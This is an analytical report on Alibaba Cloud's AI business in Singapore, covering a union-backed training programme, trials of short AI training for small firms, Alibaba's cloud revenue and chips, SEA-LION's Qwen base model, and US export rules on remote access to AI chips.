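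In early May, NTUC's secretary-general, Ng Chee Meng, asked Parliament to support an AI transition with "no jobless growth", meaning that the economy should not grow while workers lose out. Parliament backed the motion. *Parliament supports motion on ‘no jobless growth’ amid AI disruption* (Koh and Goh, 2026) reports that the manpower minister, Tan See Leng, nevertheless said AI might inevitably replace some jobs. The slogan is therefore an aim for the workforce as a whole and does not guarantee anyone's job.

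Desmond Tan took up the same theme at the Qwen Conference three weeks later. He wanted "not AI instead of workers, but AI that works for workers", Computer Weekly reported, and he presented the partnership as an example of tripartism. The term applies only loosely, because the employers' federation is not a partner and the government's role seems limited to IMDA's link with the later stages and to Tan himself, who holds office in both the government and NTUC.

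Tan's example of success involved much more than a workshop. Tech Edition's *Alibaba Cloud, TTAB and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres* describes how SIN Assurance, an accounting firm, used a CTC Grant to replace manual audit work with quality management software, automation and a chatbot. The firm retrained its staff and raised their wages by 4 per cent. The five minutes on grants and TTAB could therefore be the most valuable part of a session for employers who apply as a result.

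NTUC has since had more reason to worry about the labour market. Ng Wei Kai (2026), in *New structural gaps are appearing in the workforce*, reports that employers made 4,620 people redundant in the second quarter of 2026, although the economy had grown by about 5 per cent a year for three years. The number of redundancies was more than four times the number of places in the Alibaba programme. Ng Chee Meng named AI as only one possible cause.

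### The programme's scale

Singapore had 369,500 SMEs in 2025, according to SingStat's *Latest News & Data* (2026). If every one of 1,000 places went to a different small business, the programme would reach 0.27 per cent of them. Other schemes are considerably larger:

| Scheme | Target | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud, TTAB and STT GDC | About 1,000 enterprises, developers and students | One year |
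| Digital Accelerator Programme (Alibaba Cloud and IMDA) | Up to 3,000 SMEs and suppliers of digital services | Launched May 2025 |
| National AI Impact Programme (government) | 10,000 enterprises and 100,000 workers | Three years for the enterprises |
| NTUC LearningHub courses | Over one million training places | "Next few years" |

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *National AI Impact Programme* gives the figures for the government's scheme, and Mothership's *NTUC to offer over 1 million places for AI training* (2026) gives those for NTUC's courses. One worker can take several NTUC courses, so the million places do not mean a million people.

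Alibaba Cloud (2025) already offers companies cloud credits, AI training and technical support through its Digital Accelerator Programme. Some of these companies could now join the newer programme, so adding the two Alibaba targets together could count them twice.

Small businesses were also taking up AI quickly before the programme began. The share of SMEs using it rose from 14.5 to 23.4 per cent in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Singapore's digital economy grows to 112 bln USD in 2025* (2026). If those rates hold for all SMEs, about 35,000 more were using AI than a year earlier. A programme with 1,000 places will not visibly change that figure, so only data on its own participants could show whether it worked.

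Adoption figures can also make companies look more capable than they are. Sopri (2026) argues in *Adoption is not capability* that many Singapore firms depend on one person for all their AI capability. A programme that gives places to individual union members could easily create more such firms, unless the participants train their colleagues.

### Public benefit and customer acquisition

The programme is useful to the public partly because small companies often lack the money or staff to experiment with AI, and none of the partners mentions a fee. Much of what people learn should carry over to other tools, since an agent from any supplier needs clear instructions and someone to check its work. The union also gives participants a route to grants that can pay for a larger project. NTUC is not tied to Alibaba, since its other partners in spreading AI include Amazon Web Services, Huawei, PwC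 and KPMG.

The programme is also a good way for Alibaba Cloud to find customers. All the AI tools on offer are Alibaba's own, and the session spent most of its time on one of them. The Qoder subscription lasts a month, which is about long enough for someone to build a useful routine around the tool, and after that they have to pay to keep it. If Qoder is on NTUC's list of eligible tools, the union's subsidy might cover part of the cost. STT GDC, which sells data centre space, benefits too, because companies that complete its assessment tell it about their infrastructure.

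Under a state scheme launched in September, eligible citizens who attend any of more than 200 courses receive six months of premium AI tools, Sue-Ann Tan (2026) reports in *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre*. They can choose among products such as ChatGPT Plus, Google AI Pro and Microsoft 365 Personal. The access lasts six times as long as Alibaba's Qoder offer and gives them a chance to compare suppliers. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute warns companies against committing too early to a single AI provider, because the provider's platform may not suit them six months or a year later.

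Both readings seem right, and there is nothing improper about a supplier teaching people to use its products. But the only detailed agenda looks more like a well-run product introduction than a course. The partners could make a stronger case for public benefit by reporting how many participants still use AI at work after the licence ends, including those who switched to another company's tools.

### Whether short AI training helps small firms

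Researchers have started several trials that could answer this question, but none of the three most relevant ones appears to have published results.

A Czech programme called AI Klub is the closest comparison to the Singapore workshops. *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* (Pereira-Lopez, 2025) describes a randomised trial of the programme with 168 firms. The researchers invited 112 firms to group workshops with practical training in tools such as ChatGPT and Canva Pro, and kept the other 56 as a comparison group with no programme. The trial is small for its purpose. If half the untrained firms used AI anyway, training would have to raise that share by more than 20 percentage points for the researchers to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Effects on profits would probably be even harder to detect, because small firms' profits vary so much.

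*AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Balmaceda and Ronconi, 2025) describes a larger trial planned in Chile with about 900 owners of very small businesses. The plan is to invite half of them to a short online course that teaches AI alongside marketing, stock control and bookkeeping, and to survey both halves after about two and six months. The main difficulty is that many people ignore such invitations. If 30 per cent of those invited took the course and one in ten of those who took it started using AI as a result, AI use across the invited group would rise by only three percentage points.

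The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes a trial in which small firms attend a half-day workshop and write a plan for using AI. Some also receive AI tools or help carrying out the plan. Because every firm attends the workshop, the trial can show what the tools and support add to it, but not what the workshop achieves alone. Knowing what they add would still be valuable in Singapore, where the partners promise training, tools and support.

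Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) report the best experimental result so far in *Mapping AI into Production*. They told some of 515 fast-growing start-ups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, and those start-ups found 44 per cent more uses for it than the rest. The start-ups were taking part in a three-month online accelerator, according to Nielsen in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, so they had more time and probably more technical skill than a typical shop or accounting firm. The result suggests that a workshop should spend time on how similar businesses have changed their work. STT GDC says it will help participants find promising uses for AI, although the two-hour agenda has no separate item for this.

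Studies of firms that have already adopted new technology have found mixed results. Siedschlag and Duran (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, compared Irish firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not. The average productivity gain was small, came late and did not last. Firms that used AI for particular purposes, such as marketing or business administration, or that automated whole workflows, had larger and more lasting gains.

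An IMDA study in Singapore found a much stronger association, though for digital tools in general. Chakraborty (2026), in *Use of sector-specific road maps linked to higher revenue, tech adoption rate*, reports that firms using tools from the government's plans for their industries had 12.2 per cent higher revenue than firms that did not. The difference was 6.9 per cent in the year of adoption and 17 per cent after three or more years. Adopters also employed 4.3 per cent more people. But growing businesses are more likely to hire staff and buy software, so the tools may have caused only part of these differences.

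Alibaba Cloud and its partners could add to this evidence fairly cheaply because they are admitting participants in stages. If more small businesses apply than a stage can take, the partners could choose among them by lottery and, six months later, survey both the businesses chosen and those still waiting before admitting the rest.

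## Customers, revenue and computing capacity

Alibaba Cloud earns money from its agent products mainly by charging for the tokens a model reads and writes, renting out the computers that run agents and their tools, and selling subscriptions, such as a monthly seat for a team. One agent can bring in all three kinds of income. A retailer might pay for a Qoder seat to write the agent, for tokens each time the agent runs, and for the database and sandbox it uses. This income allows Alibaba Cloud to offer the Skills portal for free.

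Rented computing is probably the largest of the three. In May, chief executive Eddie Wu expected annual recurring revenue from models and services to reach 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) in June, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look Past Slow Growth to AI Potential* (2026). Annual recurring revenue is the current rate of regular income, scaled up to a year. In the June quarter, all of Alibaba Cloud's AI products earned 12.4 billion yuan, or about 50 billion at an annual rate. If the two figures use compatible definitions, models and services brought in about a fifth of AI revenue. Much of the rest presumably came from customers who rent AI chips to train and run their own models.

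### Three quarters of results

Alibaba's cloud revenue growth accelerated in each of the first three quarters of 2026. The table combines Alibaba's *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* and *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) with the September figures from 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026). Amounts are in billions of yuan, and capital spending is for the whole Alibaba group.

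| Quarter ended | Cloud revenue | Growth in a year | Revenue from AI products | AI share of cloud revenue | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 41.6 | 38% | 9.0 | 22% | About 27 (estimate) |
| June 2026 | 48.4 | 45% | 12.4 | 26% | 67.7 |
| September 2026 | 61.0 | 53% | 17.9 | 29% | 50.5 |

The estimate of capital spending for the March quarter is the sum of the group's operating cash flow of 9.4 billion yuan and its free cash outflow of 17.3 billion. For the other two quarters, the same calculation gives figures within one per cent of reported capital spending.

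AI revenue doubled between the March and September quarters. Total cloud revenue rose from March to June partly because Alibaba began counting its chip designer, T-Head, in the cloud division. The year-on-year growth rates are more reliable because the company restated the previous year's figures to match.

Alibaba often reports a higher AI share of revenue than the table shows. For the March quarter it reported 30 per cent, but only of revenue from external customers. The figure implies that those customers paid about 30 billion yuan, or 72 per cent of the total, and that Alibaba's own businesses paid the rest.

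None of this shows how well the Singapore launches sold. Alibaba reports cloud revenue as a single figure, with no separate figures for Qwen Cloud or the JVS products, and does not appear to disclose how much comes from outside China. It did report that the number of Model Studio customers grew eightfold in the year to March, before the conference, but did not give the number.

Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) reports that Alibaba's capital spending rose 60 per cent from a year earlier, partly because the company expects customers' agents to need more CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every computer. The language model runs on AI chips, but the commands it requests, the web pages it opens and the sandboxes it works in mostly run on CPUs. More expensive chip components and irregular purchasing also contributed to the rise, so capacity grew by less than spending.

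The cloud division's operating profit, by the company's own adjusted measure, rose to 8.8 billion yuan in the September quarter, or 14.5 per cent of its revenue (陈, 2026, *阿里最新财报*). But the laboratories that develop Qwen are in another division, along with the Qwen app and QwenWork, and that division lost 10.5 billion yuan in the same quarter. Together, the two divisions lost about 1.7 billion yuan, which gives a fairer idea of what it costs to develop and sell AI. This was an improvement on the June quarter, when they lost 8.2 billion.

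The group's profit is a poor guide to how its cloud business is doing. Net profit more than tripled to 64.4 billion yuan in the September quarter, but ifeng's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026) points out that interest and investment gains came to 73.3 billion. Alibaba's shares had nonetheless fallen about 43 per cent since the start of the year.

Capital spending in the June and September quarters came to 118 billion yuan, more than the 109 billion of cloud revenue. Wu has said he expects AI computing investments to pay for themselves within three years. In November he told analysts the group's cash flow should turn positive in the second half of 2028, and he kept the company's target of $100 billion in external cloud revenue by 2030. The whole division's annualized revenue in the September quarter was about $36 billion, including sales to other parts of Alibaba, so external revenue would have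 to at least nearly triple to reach that target.

### SEA-LION's move to Qwen

The best-known user of Qwen in the region is AI Singapore, a national research programme that develops SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on open models from American companies, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version built on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters.

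AI Singapore released SEA-LION models based on both Qwen and Gemma in the same generation, so *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026) slightly oversimplifies the change by describing it as SEA-LION swapping Llama for Qwen. AI Singapore was choosing among several base models and could choose a different one next time.

Building on another developer's model saves most of the cost of training. AI Singapore takes a model that can already write and reason, trains it further on text in languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Burmese, then tunes it to follow instructions in them. The result depends heavily on how much of these languages the base model has already learned. Llama 3.1, the base of an earlier SEA-LION version, officially supported eight languages, only one of them (Thai) from Southeast Asia. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 119 languages and dialects, including most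 of the region's main ones. AI Singapore probably chose Qwen3 mainly for its language coverage, although Qwen3 was also a stronger model in general.

Alibaba earns nothing directly when someone uses this version of SEA-LION, because Qwen3-32B has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model without paying. Companies can also run the model on their own computers. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, its weights take up 16 gigabytes and fit on a good laptop.

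Alibaba benefits indirectly from SEA-LION. Some companies will rent Alibaba's servers to run it, and developers who know Qwen may later pay for a larger model. SEA-LION is also good publicity. Andy Lee, Alibaba Cloud's managing director for Singapore and Thailand, singled it out at the conference, and Computer Weekly reports that companies across Southeast Asia use it for complex translations.

SEA-LION is weak evidence for the products launched that day. It shows that AI Singapore, a capable public body, examined an open Qwen model and found it good enough to build on. AI Singapore could not have done the same with Qwen3.7-Max, because its weights are closed, and translation does not test whether a model can work as an agent.

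### The start-ups on show

Alibaba Cloud also presented three smaller users of Qwen. FingerDance turns speech, including Singapore's local English, into sign language performed by a digital avatar. Its co-founder Kevin Kung said that many deaf people have a visual first language, so captions do not fully serve them. He said about 500,000 people in Singapore have hearing loss. ArchAIve reads faded handwritten Chinese documents, some from the 1900s, and makes digital copies. FizzDragon uses agents to turn written stories into short dramas.

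Alibaba chose these examples, and the conference report gives no user numbers, revenue or measures of quality for any of them. Only FizzDragon clearly uses agents. ArchAIve must use a different Qwen model from the one launched that day, because the original Qwen3.7-Max could not process images. Lee said the company has a big presence in media, gaming, retail and e-commerce, which may better indicate where its paying customers in the region are.

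### American and Chinese rivals in Singapore

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run large cloud businesses in Singapore. They can offer customers Claude, GPT or Gemini, none of which Qwen Cloud carries. They also have an advantage because many companies already keep their email, documents and databases with one of them. An agent works best close to the data it needs, and moving that data to another provider takes time and money.

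Huawei competes with Alibaba more directly. Like Alibaba, it is a Chinese company that designs its own AI chips and sells cloud services, so a customer who rules out Chinese suppliers will buy from neither. Ho describes Singapore as a proving ground for competing Eastern and Western business models in AI.

Alibaba's main attractions are its low token prices and its open models, which a customer can try without committing to its cloud. It also knows online retail better than most of its rivals. It is unclear how much business this has won it in Singapore. Alibaba cites the research firm Omdia, which put its 2025 share of China's AI cloud market at 38.1 per cent, but no comparable figure for Singapore seems to be public.

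Singapore's institutions have avoided choosing between American and Chinese technology. NTUC works with Amazon and Huawei as well as Alibaba, and AI Singapore has built on both American and Chinese models. Alibaba can therefore compete in Singapore, but it has no privileged position there.

### The Zhenwu chips

Alibaba designs its own AI chips partly because US export controls limit which American chips it can buy. In May, T-Head released the Zhenwu M890, the chip Qwen3.7-Max used for its 35-hour programming run. In August, Alibaba Cloud began renting out a system of linked M890 chips that can run models with more than two trillion parameters, which is enough capacity for Qwen3.8-Max.

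Alibaba presented the successor, the Zhenwu V900, in September. According to Alibaba Cloud, it has three times the performance of the M890, 216 gigabytes of memory, and a connection that moves 1,200 gigabytes a second between chips. The connection speed matters because the largest models have to be split across several chips, which exchange intermediate results for every token. The V900 can also calculate with numbers stored in four bits instead of eight, which halves the memory a model needs but usually reduces its accuracy somewhat.

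Alibaba has not said which task the threefold gain refers to. If Alibaba compared four-bit arithmetic on the new chip with eight-bit arithmetic on the old one, customers who need eight-bit precision would see a smaller improvement. Outsiders will have to wait to test the claim, because mass production and sales are not due to begin until the first quarter of 2027.

T-Head had shipped 470,000 AI chips by February 2026, and more than 60 per cent of them served external customers through Alibaba Cloud, according to National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. That would be at least 282,000 chips, but Alibaba's results for March 2026 mention only "over 100,000" Zhenwu chips on its public cloud. The larger figure may include older designs or chips in systems reserved for single customers. By the end of June, more than 650 external customers were using Zhenwu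 chips, including over 30 carmakers and autonomous driving companies by an earlier count. The chips are in commercial use, although most of Alibaba's examples are from industries in China.

### Twenty gigawatts by 2032

At the September conference, Wu set a target for Alibaba Cloud to operate more than 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity worldwide by 2032. Data centre companies measure capacity in electrical power because power limits how many chips a site can run.

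Singapore's entire electricity demand peaks at roughly 8 gigawatts, so Alibaba's data centres would be able to draw about two and a half times as much as the whole country. Running at full power all year, they would use:

20 gigawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 175 terawatt-hours

That is about three times Singapore's annual consumption. Actual use would be lower, since data centres seldom run at full capacity. Even so, hardly any of this growth could happen in Singapore, where land and power are scarce and the government limits new data centres.

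On 19 November, less than two months after the target of building more than 20GW of data centres worldwide was set, Wu said that changes in computing policy around the world might force the company to lower it and to reduce capital spending somewhat, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. He did not give a new figure. Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects most of its new AI computing power to come from T-Head after 2027, and that it will invest heavily to expand production.

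Alibaba had also been planning to expand abroad. In September 2025 it announced its first data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands, and more in other countries, including Malaysia. Brazil and Malaysia are now among the places where American chips will be hardest for it to get.

### The new American chip rule

The policy change Wu referred to was mainly a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, had long restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent time on such chips in a third country. According to BIS (2026), the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way.

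Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two ways the rule affects Singapore. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. They also need one to send the chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or parent is in China.

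"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, has about 15,800 points, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. That might be enough to serve a modest number of customers, but it is very little for training a leading model. Linked data centres count as one, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading chips across them.

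Data centres already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future chips.

Alibaba does not appear to have disclosed which chips serve Alibaba Cloud's Singapore region, and its figures for Zhenwu chips do not give locations. If the region depends on a large number of American chips, Alibaba or the owner of the data centre will probably need a licence to keep using them as before. Selling the service to a Singaporean shop would not obviously change this, because Alibaba receives the computing power first.

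Alibaba could send its own Zhenwu chips to Singapore instead, but it also needs them in China, where it is losing access to American chips too. The V900 is not yet on sale. Using Zhenwu chips outside China may also carry a legal risk, because American controls can apply to chips made abroad with American technology.

The rule also gives Alibaba's American rivals an advantage. Qualifying companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in Singapore without a licence if the exporter reports the transaction. Amazon could therefore add new NVIDIA chips there while Alibaba and Singaporean cloud companies wait for permission.

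Ganglani (2026) reports in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* that Wu told analysts the rule will affect next year's products and services. He suggested that cloud growth could slow to between 30 and 45 per cent before recovering to 50 per cent or more by 2028. He thought it too early to judge the effect on Qwen, but said T-Head's current chips can train very large models.

Tencent's managers gave a more detailed answer. Its strategy chief, James Mitchell, expected no effect on the cloud business, which mostly runs finished models and needs surprisingly few Chinese chips for that. But its president, Martin Lau, said the next Tencent model would take longer to train and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". If the same is true of Alibaba, customers in Singapore should be able to keep using today's Qwen models but may wait longer for better ones.

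### Concerns about a Chinese provider

Companies considering Alibaba Cloud also have to think about who could see their data. Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and Alibaba is subject to it even though its international business is based in Singapore. Storing data in Singapore makes it harder for the Chinese state to demand access and easier to challenge such a demand, but it leaves open what the state could order the parent company to do.

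The most serious public accusation came in November 2025, when the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba had given Chinese authorities access to customer data and helped China's military target the United States. Alibaba called the claims completely false, and the newspaper could not verify them. No public evidence has since shown that Chinese authorities took data from Alibaba Cloud's customers in Singapore.

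A better-documented case dates from late 2021, when an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging program used worldwide, and reported it to the program's developers, as good practice requires. China's industry ministry then suspended a security partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry as well. The case shows that the state expects early access to sensitive security information and can punish the company for not providing it, but it does not show that the state reads customers' files.

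American measures against Alibaba are a separate risk. The Pentagon has put the company on its list of "Chinese military companies", though Alibaba denies that it is one. US lawmakers have also threatened penalties over distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Morningstar names the listing and the threats among the reasons Alibaba's shares fell by 27 per cent in a month. The listing restricts what the Pentagon may buy, directly or through its suppliers, but does not stop a Singaporean shop from using Qwen. A company that sells to the US military, or hopes to, has much more reason to avoid Qwen.

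Customers also need the service to continue. Alibaba Cloud closed its data centres in India and Australia in 2024, and customers there had to move their systems elsewhere. That September, a fire in a building owned by Digital Realty put part of Alibaba's Singapore region out of service. A fire can happen to any provider, and customers can prepare for one by keeping copies in a second location. It is harder to prepare for a provider leaving the country, although Alibaba Cloud seems unlikely to leave Singapore while it runs its international business from there.

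American providers pose some of the same risks to a Singaporean company. US courts can order them to hand over data stored abroad, and the US government has just shown that it can quickly change what Singapore may import. But US policy currently works against Alibaba and favours its American competitors. An agent built on an open-weight model, with its Skills and data kept in formats that other providers accept, would be the easiest to move if that policy became stricter.
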